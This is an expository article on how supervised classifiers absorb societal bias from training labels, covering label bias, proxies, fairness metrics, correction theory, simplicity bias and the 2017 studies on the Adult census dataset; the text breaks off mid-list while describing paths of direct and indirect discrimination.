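# How Machine-Learning Models Learn Societal Bias from Training Labels

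## Sensitive attributes, labels and how they become correlated

Societal bias in a machine-learning model is a pattern in its outputs that favours one group of people over another, such as men over women, and that stems from prejudice or inequality in the society that produced its data. A model can acquire this bias without any programmer intending it. Models that classify people, texts or pictures mostly learn from past examples, each with a label that a person or institution recorded, such as "hired", "toxic" or "repaid the loan". If those labels are correlated with sex, race or dialect, a model that fits them well can learn the correlation.

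Researchers call this kind of learning supervised classification. Each training example pairs a set of features, which are the model's inputs, with a label, which is the recorded answer. A hiring dataset might hold every past applicant's years of experience, degree subject and interview score as features, and "hired" or "not hired" as the label. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the developer then applies the model to new applicants. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) uses X for the features, Y for the label and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the model's prediction. Accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y), the share of cases in which the prediction and label agree. Developers usually measure it on a test set, which contains examples that came from the same process as the training data but were kept out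 of training. When labels are coded as 1 or 0, the most accurate rule is to predict 1 whenever more than half of the people with the same features have the label 1, regardless of why they have it.

A sensitive attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not improperly influence a decision. Even when A is left out of the features, proxies such as marital status or postcode carry much of the same information.

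A label is different from the true target, which is what the label is meant to represent. "Hired", for example, represents something like "able to do the job", which the dataset may not contain at all. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) uses y for the recorded label and z for the label an unbiased process would have produced, which almost no one who trains a model has.

### Three senses of "spurious"

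Researchers often call an unwanted link between an attribute and a label a "spurious correlation", but they use the term in different ways. Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers on the subject in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Only 12 used the statistician's definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a common cause and neither variable affects the other. Another 126 applied the term to correlations that fail on new data, and 80 to correlations that do harm. Others applied it to correlations that were irrelevant to the task or that no human would use, and some papers used more than one of these senses. For societal bias, the senses worth distinguishing are that a correlation is not causal, that it is not stable from one setting to another, and that it is not acceptable to use.

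A correlation can be reliable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night sky, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but a forecaster with only a light meter could predict the tides fairly well.

A correlation can also be unstable, which is a separate problem. Photographers mostly find cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model trained on their pictures may rely on the background and mistake a cow on yellow ground for a camel. This shortcut wrongs nobody, but it fails when the setting changes. Sometimes using the model changes the setting. Barocas and colleagues describe an early healthcare system that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of pneumonia, probably because they were more likely to receive in-patient care. If a hospital turned asthmatics away because of that prediction,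 they would no longer receive that care, and the correlation would disappear.

Sometimes a decision-maker also should not use a link even though it is stable, perhaps even causal. Barocas and colleagues note that younger defendants are more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for being young because they see young people as less culpable.

Work on societal bias mostly needs this last sense, in which a spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that the model should not rely on, whether or not the link is real. That judgement has to come from outside the data. Barocas and colleagues compare the association of smoking with cancer, which a developer wants a model to learn, with the association of girls with pink, which the developer may not want it to learn. A learning algorithm extracts both in the same way. A correlation that involves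 a sensitive attribute is not necessarily spurious in this sense. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the pictures of blond people show women, and models that classify hair colour tend to use sex as a cue, but Bell and Wang see little harm in this.

### Where the correlation comes from

Sensitive attributes and labels are often correlated in the datasets that researchers use to study fairness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of positive labels by group in several of these datasets. The label gap is the difference between the two groups' shares.

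| Dataset | Positive label | Share in each group | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census records) | income above $50,000 | men 31%, women 11% | 20 points |
| German (credit applicants) | good credit risk | over 25s 73%, others 58% | 15 points |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida) | no reoffence | white 61%, black 48% | 13 points |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs) | condition present | light skin 28%, dark skin 19% | 9 points |
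| NIH (chest X-rays) | pathology present | men 41%, women 40% | 1 point |

A gap of this kind can arise in at least four ways, and the number alone does not tell them apart.

The groups may differ in the true target because society treated them differently before anyone collected data. The income gap in the Adult data is presumably mostly of this kind, since the earnings are real. Many American occupations are heavily male or heavily female, and the age at which people start programming differs between the sexes, so even an accurate record of programming experience will reflect gender stereotypes. Such cases are hard because that experience is also relevant to a programming job.

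The people who assign the labels may also judge the groups differently. A model trained on managers' performance reviews learns the managers' prejudices, and one trained on graded school essays learns the graders' prejudices. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that there are unbiased labels nobody observes, and that a labeller distorts them while otherwise trying to be accurate. The result is label bias, meaning errors that differ systematically between groups, as when a clerk misfiles only the applications of qualified women. If the clerk instead misfiled a tenth of all applications at random, the errors would be label noise. Label bias can arise without ill will. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who outline structures in medical images. They often draw the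 boundary too tight or too loose where contrast is low, as it is for some skin tones.

A gap can appear even if every record is correct, because the record measures the wrong thing. Developers who cannot observe crime or ability use proxy labels, such as arrests for crime and sales figures or grades for ability. But police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, which affects who is arrested, and a sale may fall through because the customer disliked the salesperson's accent. Barocas and colleagues regard errors in the definition of the target as especially serious, since they are guaranteed to carry over into the predictions. Some targets can be recorded directly, as when a court notes who failed to appear. Health need cannot, and the use of spending on care to measure it is the best-known case of a proxy label.

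The remaining source of correlation is selection. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women are qualified, but a dataset includes every man, every unqualified woman and only half of the qualified women, because the other half applied elsewhere. Out of 1,000 women, 750 remain, of whom 250 are qualified. The share of positive labels is then 50% for men and 33% for women, even though every label is correct and the two populations are equally qualified. A related problem, called selective labels, arises when an earlier decision determines who has a label at all. For example, a bank observes repayment only for the people it lent to.

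Real datasets mix these sources. As Wick and colleagues point out, the COMPAS records cover people processed by one Florida county's justice system in 2013 and 2014, under that county's pattern of policing, and the label counts anyone the police did not catch within two years as law-abiding. Inequality, a proxy label and selection may all have contributed to the 13 points in the table, but the table cannot show how much each contributed.

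### Under-representation is a different problem

Having too few women or minority members in the data, a common explanation for biased models, does not by itself link the attribute to the label. If a dataset has 1,000 men and 50 women, and half of each group has a positive label, the label gap is zero. Underrepresentation usually does harm by making the model less accurate for the smaller group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a filter for fake accounts. A rare name is a warning sign where most people share a small stock of names, but is uninformative where names are diverse. A model trained mainly on the first population will wrongly block users from the second.

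Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of having too few examples and having corrupted labels by damaging training data in controlled ways and testing on data they had not altered. They measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model finds. On the Adult data, the gap was 8 percentage points with the original training set, 9 after they removed 80% of the women, and 52 when they instead changed 80% of the women's positive labels to negative. Across eight combinations of dataset and attribute, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. However, changing labels had no clear effect on COMPAS, and the test data kept any bias already in the original labels. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a shortage of examples and corrupted labels are separate problems, and that on data like these, corrupted labels usually widen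 the gap more.

### Measuring the difference between groups

If a and b are two groups, such as men and women, P(Y = 1 | A = a) is the probability of a positive label among members of group a. The standard measures compare such probabilities.

- The label gap is P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b). It describes the data before any model exists.
- The prediction gap is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), the same difference for the model's predictions. Demographic parity holds if it is zero, so that the model accepts the same share of each group.
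- Equal opportunity holds if P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). Among people with a positive label, the model accepts the same share of each group. That share is the true positive rate.
- Equalised odds holds if the groups also have the same false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A), the share of people with a negative label whom the model nevertheless accepts.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* to fix two defects of demographic parity. First, an employer can achieve parity by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as the percentages match. Second, if the label gap is not zero, parity rules out even a model that predicts every label correctly. Equalised odds always allows such a model, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is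 zero in every group. Hardt and colleagues counted this as an advantage because it aligns fairness with accuracy, but it is an advantage only if the labels are right.

Even with correct labels, these measures cannot always distinguish a score that looks like profiling from one that does not. Hardt and colleagues prove this in the same paper by constructing two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with a marker of group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score is a person's wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repaying a loan. Only the first score looks like profiling, but the probabilities are chosen so that attribute, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test that uses only those three quantities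 must therefore give the same result for both.

### A worked example of label bias

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. A labeller wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified women but makes no other mistakes, so the labels are positive for 500 men (50%) and 400 women (40%). Suppose also that a model reproduces these labels exactly, though real models may copy fewer of the mistakes, depending on their proxy features and decision threshold. The table compares this model with one that identifies every qualified person correctly.

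| | Copies the labels, scored on the labels | Copies the labels, scored on true qualification | Finds the truly qualified, scored on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| True positive rate, men | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, women | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate, men | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate, women | 0% | 0% | 17% |

When scored against the recorded labels, the copying model has perfect accuracy and satisfies equalised odds, even though it rejects 100 of the 500 qualified women. The model that judges everyone's qualification correctly scores 5 points lower on accuracy and violates equalised odds, because it accepts the 100 qualified women among the 600 with a negative label. A developer who used this test to choose between them would pick the copying model, which repeats the labeller's prejudice.

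The prediction gap of 10 points remains visible, but it does not prove that the labeller is biased. It is within the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) quotes as requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's, since 40% is exactly 80% of 50%. More fundamentally, an honest labeller would produce the same totals if only 400 women were qualified. If q is the share of women who are truly qualified and f is the share of those whom the labeller rejects, the labels show only the product q × (1 − f) = 0.4. That fits q = 0.5 and f = 0.2, but it fits q = 0.4 and f = 0 equally well. Somebody who assumes that women are as qualified as men can solve for f. *How to be fair?* (2024) treats the general problem similarly. It examines whether a dataset could have come from label bias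 in a world that satisfies demographic parity, so its answer depends on assuming such a world.

Testing a model on labels that share the bias of its training labels cannot reveal that bias. Barocas and colleagues write that equalising error rates against an inadequate target "does no good". Hardt and colleagues warned in their original 2016 paper that the target might itself be biased, yet *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) still describes standard evaluation as assuming that labels represent the truth. This assumption can reverse a conclusion about whether fairness reduces accuracy. Wick and colleagues simulated labels with a known bias and trained a series of classifiers under increasing pressure towards demographic parity. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The simulation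 assumed that the groups were equally qualified, and Wick and colleagues say that the result need not hold where they are not.

Faulty reference labels can also raise a false alarm about bias. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of the cervical spine on 76 images, once against experts' outlines and once against another model's. Noise hid a clinically negligible difference between age groups in the comparison with experts, but the difference was statistically significant in the comparison with the other model, even though the predictions were the same.

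Some researchers have tried to detect label bias using only the labelled data. Parikh and colleagues train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest and count how often it confidently disagrees with the label in each group. This can work if the labeller's errors are irregular enough that the model does not learn them. It would find nothing in the worked example, because the model there has learned all the errors. Parikh and colleagues also call their figures proxy estimates that may reflect the model's own mistakes. Firmer evidence requires something from outside the labels, such as a better measurement of the same people or errors that the researcher deliberately introduced. Such evidence was long scarce. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observed that papers on fairness commonly acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure whether they are.

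## What theory predicts when labels are biased

A model trained in the standard way tends to predict the average recorded label for people with the same inputs, whether or not those labels are right. It therefore reproduces a labeller's bias to the extent that its inputs reveal who belongs to which group. Whether this leads to unequal decisions also depends on the pattern of the labeller's errors and on the cut-off used to turn the model's scores into decisions.

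### The average recorded label

Training assigns each prediction a penalty, called the loss, and adjusts the model to make the average loss small. A common loss is the squared difference between the label and the model's score, which is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a share p of the people with the same inputs have the label 1. If the model gives all of them the score s, their average loss is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s². The slope is 2(s − p), so the loss is smallest at s = p. The logistic loss, also standard, is smallest at the same point. This result holds whether p reflects people's true outcomes or bias in how they were labeled.

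Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, compared a model's loss with that of an ideal score based on both the inputs and the sensitive attribute. For squared loss, the difference, or excess loss, has three sources: limited training data, a type of model too simple to express the average label for given inputs, and information about the label that is in the attribute but not in the inputs. If the excess loss is small, the model must be nearly calibrated for every group. For example, among people who score 0.8, about 80% of the men and about 80% of the women have a positive label. The average calibration error is at most four times the square root of the excess loss.

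Liu and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, on the 48,842 people in the Adult census records. The scores were calibrated by sex and by race when the model received those attributes, and only slightly less calibrated when it did not. More training data improved calibration but did not remove the difference in average scores between groups with the same recorded label.

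Calibration is measured against the recorded labels, so it does not guarantee fairness. If a labeller rejects a fifth of qualified women, a score of 0.8 for a qualified woman is perfectly calibrated.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives a general formula for labelling errors that depend only on a person's group and true label. Let t be the true probability that someone with given inputs is qualified. If the labeller rejects a share f of the qualified people in a group and accepts a share e of the unqualified, the average recorded label is (1 − f − e)t + e. As long as f + e is below 1, these errors preserve the ranking within each group but can change it between groups. With f = 0.2 and e = 0 for women only, a woman with a 90% chance of being qualified gets a score of 0.72, while a man with a 75% chance gets 0.75. The formula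 assumes that everyone has a label. If an earlier decision determined who has one, the model's bias can run in the opposite direction.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not suffice

Leaving sex or race out of a model's inputs is called fairness through unawareness. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this approach as generally insufficient because other features can act as proxies for the ones left out. The hiring example from the previous section shows how much bias can remain.

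In that example, equal numbers of men and women are qualified, but the labeller gives positive labels to all of the qualified men and only 80% of the qualified women. Now suppose the labeller rejects the other 20% at random, so no model can predict which qualified women are rejected. The inputs omit sex and show exactly who is qualified, but they include a proxy, such as a hobby, that matches a person's sex with probability q.

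Among qualified people with the "male" value of the proxy, a share q are men and the rest are women. Their average label is q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 0.8, or 0.8 + 0.2q. For the "female" value, the average is 1 − 0.2q. The two scores differ by 0.2(2q − 1). Because some men have the female value and some women have the male one, the gap in average scores between qualified men and qualified women is this difference multiplied by 2q − 1 again, or 0.2(2q − 1)².

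| q | Score with the male value | Score with the female value | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.128 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

A weak proxy thus passes on very little of the bias, and a strong one passes on most of it. If q is 0.5, the proxy doesn't help predict sex and every qualified person scores 0.9, so the labeller's prejudice against women lowers the men's scores too. But several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. If three independent features each match a person's sex 80% of the time, the sex indicated by most of them is correct about 90% of the time.

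Ceccon and colleagues similarly trained a classifier on real datasets to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares this AUC with the gaps in true positive rate from their label-changing experiment when they changed every positive label in the disadvantaged group to negative. The models in that experiment did not receive the attribute.

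| Dataset and attribute | AUC for guessing the attribute | Gap, original labels | Gap, all positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 48 points |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 points | 63 points |
| Crime rates of US communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 points | 67 points |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 55 points |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 9 points | 28 points |
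| German, age | 0.79 | 7 points | 25 points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 points | 15 points |
| Folktables (US employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 points | 9 points |

The four datasets with the strongest proxies had the four largest gaps. These datasets differ in many other ways, so Ceccon and colleagues also removed features from the Adult and Folktables data one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the attribute. As the proxies weakened, changing labels had less effect on the gap. Removing a feature can also remove evidence about the label, but the result fits the calculation. So does the finding that changing the minority's labels in Folktables also lowered the majority's true positive rate, as one would expect if the model could not distinguish the groups.

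Unawareness can therefore work if the proxies are weak. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports that dropping the protected attributes did better than explicit fairness methods on synthetic loan data. One explanation it gives is that these attributes were only weakly correlated with the other features, and it warns that real lending data may contain stronger proxies.

### How a cut-off changes the result

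The gap in decisions depends on the cut-off as well as the gap in average scores. At q = 0.9, qualified applicants score either 0.98 or 0.82. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts all of them, so there is no gap among the qualified even though the model learned from biased labels. A cut-off of 0.9, which an employer with few vacancies might choose, accepts only people with the male value of the proxy. It therefore accepts 90% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women, a gap of 80 percentage points, compared with 20 in the labels.

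Even with the weak proxy (q = 0.6), the same cut-off of 0.9 is harmful. It falls between the scores 0.92 and 0.88, so it accepts 60% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women. The two groups' average scores differ by less than 0.01, so an audit of average scores alone would miss the disparity.

The favourable result at a cut-off of 0.5 also depends on the inputs determining who is qualified, and usually they leave some doubt. If the model can identify women exactly, it gives a woman whose true chance of being qualified is t a score of 0.8t. She then needs a true chance of 62.5% to reach the cut-off, while a man needs only 50%. The labeller's bias therefore still excludes women whose chance of being qualified is between 50% and 62.5%.

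### Labels from a biased but well-meaning agent

These calculations take the labeller's error rates as given. Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum, in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, instead derive the errors from an assumption about how the labeller behaves. In their model, a true label function y_true gives the probability of each label for a person with inputs x, and it satisfies a fairness condition such as demographic parity. The labeller's function y_bias violates the condition by a certain amount. Among all functions that violate it by that amount, it is the closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution has a simple form:

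y_bias(y | x) ∝ y_true(y | x) · exp(−λ c(x, y))

Here c expresses the fairness condition, λ sets the strength of the bias, and ∝ means that the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. If there are several conditions, the exponent is a sum of terms, one for each condition, each with its own λ.

For demographic parity and a single group, the formula means that the labeller multiplies the odds of a positive label by one constant for members of the group and by another for everyone else. Odds are the probability of a positive label divided by that of a negative one. If the constant for women is 1/4, a woman with a 50% chance of being qualified has odds of 1, which become 1/4, so her chance of a positive label is 20%. A true chance of 90% becomes 69%, and 99% becomes 96%.

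A developer who knew λ could undo this multiplication by weighting the examples, without changing any labels. Among the women with an even chance, 20% of labels are positive and 80% negative. Weighting each positive example by 0.8 and each negative one by 0.2 gives the positives and negatives the same total weight, 0.16, so the weighted average returns to one half. Jiang and Nachum prove that, in general, training on data weighted this way is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than before. They also prove that a flexible enough model still converges to the true label function, although perhaps slowly. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. Another version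 of the bound uses the data's intrinsic dimension, which may be lower.

In practice no one knows λ, so the algorithm searches for it. It trains a classifier, checks how much the predictions violate the fairness condition, and adjusts the weights. If the classifier accepts too few women, it gives more weight to women with positive labels and less to women with negative ones. Jiang and Nachum repeated these steps 100 times in their experiments. The fairness condition guides the search, so the algorithm finds the true labels only if they satisfy that condition.

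They tested the method on five standard fairness datasets. On Adult, it reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in US communities, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates are measured against the recorded labels, so we cannot tell from them whether the method recovered the true labels or merely imposed parity.

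Only one of the experiments had known true labels. Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training on the altered labels gave 88.2% accuracy on correct test labels, compared with 97.9% after training on the true ones. Their method reached 97.0%, and the best of the alternatives 94.1%, but their method had the advantage of being told the correct target, that about 10% of digits should be 2s. The result for ordinary training shows a limit of the argument about averages. About 80% of the labels for images of a 7 were still correct, so a model that learned the average of the labels and chose the most likely digit would have lost no accuracy. The real model lost accuracy, perhaps because it fitted some individual wrong labels.

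In this model, the labeller can be biased only where the inputs leave doubt about whether someone is qualified. If they show for certain that a woman is qualified, her odds of being qualified are infinite, and multiplying them by 1/4 changes nothing. This may describe a conscientious reviewer, but it rules out the hiring example, in which the labeller rejects women who are plainly qualified. Brown and Dai (2020), in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, object to the model because they find it unintuitive that the researcher's choice of fairness measure determines what form the label bias takes.

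### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models a population in which a share r belongs to a disadvantaged group, B, and the rest to group A. Each group has a best possible classifier. Both classifiers accept the same share of their group and disagree with the true label with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone. A biased labeller then changes each positive label in B to negative with probability f, whether the person is obviously qualified or a doubtful case.

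Ordinary training can fail abruptly in this setting. Of the members of B whom the best classifier accepts, a share (1 − η)(1 − f) have a positive recorded label. Once that share falls below one half, the rule that is most accurate on the recorded labels rejects everyone in B. If η is 0.25, this happens as soon as the labeller changes more than a third of the positive labels to negative.

Blum and Stangl show that requiring equal opportunity, measured on the biased labels themselves, can prevent this. Because the labeller changes positive labels at random, the best classifier accepts the same share of the remaining positives as before, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. The constraint also discourages rejecting everyone in B, because the classifier would then have to reject all the positives in A too, which would add many errors if A is large.

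Their theorem also allows people to be missing from the data. Let β₊ and β₋ be the probabilities that a truly positive and a truly negative member of B enter the dataset. With unlimited data, the constraint recovers the best classifier if both of these hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2f) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2f)] > 0

Rejecting everyone in both groups gives a lower error on the biased data if the first condition fails, and accepting everyone does if the second fails. When nobody is missing from the data, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to rf < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)). With η = 0.25 and groups of equal size, the constraint works until the labeller changes two thirds of the positive labels, which is twice the limit for ordinary training. If B is less than a third of the population, the constraint works for any f below 1.

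The equalised odds constraint fails under label bias even when the best classifier makes no mistakes, because every qualified member of B whose label was changed counts as a false positive. Reweighting B's examples to match A's share of positive labels works when label bias is the only bias, but can fail when people are also missing from the data. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of each group is truly positive, the labeller changes half of B's positives to negatives, and two thirds of B's true negatives never enter the data. A quarter of the remaining labels in B are then positive, as in A, so the reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the people in B's data whom the best classifier would accept have a negative label.

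Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, using an example in which positive members of B are missing from the training data. That objection does not apply if the labels are wrong but nobody is missing, since the best classifier still accepts the same share of each group. Sharma and Deshpande later derived exact conditions under which a demographic parity constraint recovers the best classifier. They also proved that the equal opportunity result still holds when η varies from person to person, provided η stays below a limit that is less than one half and the groups have equal shares of true positives.

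The most questionable assumption is that groups have equal shares of true positives. Brown and Dai observe that most work on label bias makes this assumption. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that it may be unrealistic in some settings, but defend it for certain crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. If the shares differ, the best classifier may itself violate equal opportunity. For example, if η is 0.4 and the best classifier accepts half of one group and 80% of the other, its true positive rates are 60% and 86%, so a strict equal opportunity constraint rules out that classifier.

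Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They used equalised odds, which also works in theory when positive members of B are missing but the labels are correct. Their model had only seven parameters. With equal groups, its decisions matched those of the best classifier 84% of the time after training on 300 examples, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000. At 3,000 examples, a model trained without the equalised-odds constraint was closer to the best classifier than the constrained model when 20% or fewer of B's positives were missing. When the best classifier accepted 50% of B and 80% of A, the constrained model's match within B fell to 42%, even with 30,000 examples.

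Akpinar and colleagues also found that equalised odds failed under label bias. Blum and Stangl had already shown this, so the result does not contradict the equal opportunity theorem, but it does confirm that a correction has to suit the way the labels went wrong. Brown and Dai found most of the fairness methods they tried surprisingly robust to biased labels. One method, however, was affected more by whether the labeller had also wrongly accepted members of the advantaged group than by how many labels were wrong.

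### Why training may favour an easily learned attribute

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a sensitive attribute affects the score only if it adds information about the recorded label that the other inputs lack. In practice, training can also make a model rely on an attribute that adds no such information. Researchers attribute this partly to simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple patterns before, or instead of, complex ones.

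In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse a case where the label depends only on a "core" feature, such as a boat in a picture. A spurious feature, such as the blue water behind the boat, is correlated with the core one. To measure how much the model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label.

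In ordinary linear regression with enough data, the expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero. It becomes positive with ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the model's weights that often improves accuracy on new data. For example, if the label equals the core feature, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the best weights without a penalty are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. With a penalty of strength 0.1, they are about 0.81 and 0.14, because splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one. The spurious weight is 0.24 at strength 1 and falls to 0.07 at strength 10, where the penalty shrinks both weights towards zero.

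Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty that gives the best accuracy lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising as the penalty increases. A developer who tunes a model for accuracy on similar data will therefore get one that relies somewhat on the background. They also link a feature's simplicity to how it varies. The pixels of blue water tend to change together, which makes the background easy to learn. When they altered pictures of boats and trucks to weaken this shared pattern, reliance on the background fell. By analogy, an attribute such as sex could be easy to learn if it affects many inputs at once.

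Large models can behave as if they had such a penalty even when the developer sets it to zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random-features models, which pass the inputs through a fixed random layer and train only the final weights. When these models are over-parameterised (have far more parameters than examples), their predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size of that penalty depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside the model. In the paper's simulations, one common function led to clear reliance on the spurious feature while a nearly linear one led to almost none, so over-parameterisation does not always cause the problem. The theorem does not cover two-layer neural networks, but those trained on images also relied on spurious features with little or no explicit penalty.

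The order in which a model learns features also matters. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A strong feature that usually agrees with the label reduces the loss quickly, so the model learns it early. Using an approximation that suits very wide networks, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that the model at first learns the spurious feature faster than the core one if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious feature must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core one at 90% agreement, and more than five times as strong at 60%.

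*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) avoids that approximation and analyses a nonlinear network directly. In an XOR task, the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input predicts it alone. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, prioritises the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) seems to conclude the opposite, that small batches favour core features and only training on all the data at once favours shortcuts. The results may be compatible, because the second analysis concerns which features dominate in the long run. It also assumes that a network contains separate parts specialised for different features.

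The amount of training data can change which feature a model relies on. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus a list of corrections to it. Suppose a shortcut predicts 90% of labels correctly and a more complex rule predicts 99%, but the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. The shortcut needs about 0.47 bits of correction per example and the complex rule about 0.08, so the complex rule gives the shorter description only above about 2,600 examples. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

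More data can therefore stop a model from relying on a crude shortcut, but Kasetty and colleagues also identify cases in which less data helps, because it keeps the model from learning complex, unreliable cues. A labeller's prejudice could create such a cue. If graders mark down one dialect only in certain types of essay, a model trained on a few hundred essays may miss the pattern, while one trained on a million may reproduce it.

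## The 2017 studies on census income data

In 2017, several researchers studied discrimination in machine learning using the same American census records, in which men are nearly three times as likely as women to have a high income. Models trained on these records reproduce most of that difference. This is good evidence that models learn group differences in recorded labels, but weaker evidence that they learn prejudice, because nobody can tell from the records how much of the income difference is due to discrimination.

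"Zhang et al." can mean either of two teams in this literature. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2017), Zhang, Wu and Wu measured discrimination in the records themselves. They also wrote a companion paper about predictions, *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (2017). In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (January 2018), Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell trained a model against a second model that predicts people's sex. Beutel, Chen and colleagues had done the same a few months earlier in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017).

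### The Adult dataset

All four papers use the Adult dataset from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. Its label is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and its features include age, education, occupation, weekly working hours, marital status, race and sex. Another feature, "relationship", has values such as "husband" and "wife", which make it a strong proxy for sex.

Adult's documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the records to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. They did this by matching the dataset's columns against more than 400 survey variables. They also found more than 300 fairness papers that had used Adult, the earliest from 2009. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists dozens of them.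 The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) acknowledges Adult's problems and adds newer census data, but still includes Adult because it is a de facto benchmark.

Results on Adult are not always comparable across papers. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, notes that five earlier papers reported accuracies on Adult that differed by up to 17 percentage points, and attributes such differences to how researchers prepare and split the data.

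### Separating direct from indirect discrimination

Zhang, Wu and Wu wanted to separate discrimination from other reasons for a difference between groups. Their example is a bank that decides on loans. They draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, which gives three paths from race to the decision:

- Race → Loan. The bank treats applicants differently because of their race, which is direct discrimination.
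- Race → Postcode → Loan. The bank relies on applicants' postcodes, which reflect where people of different races live. This is indirect discrimination, and the practice is known as redlining.
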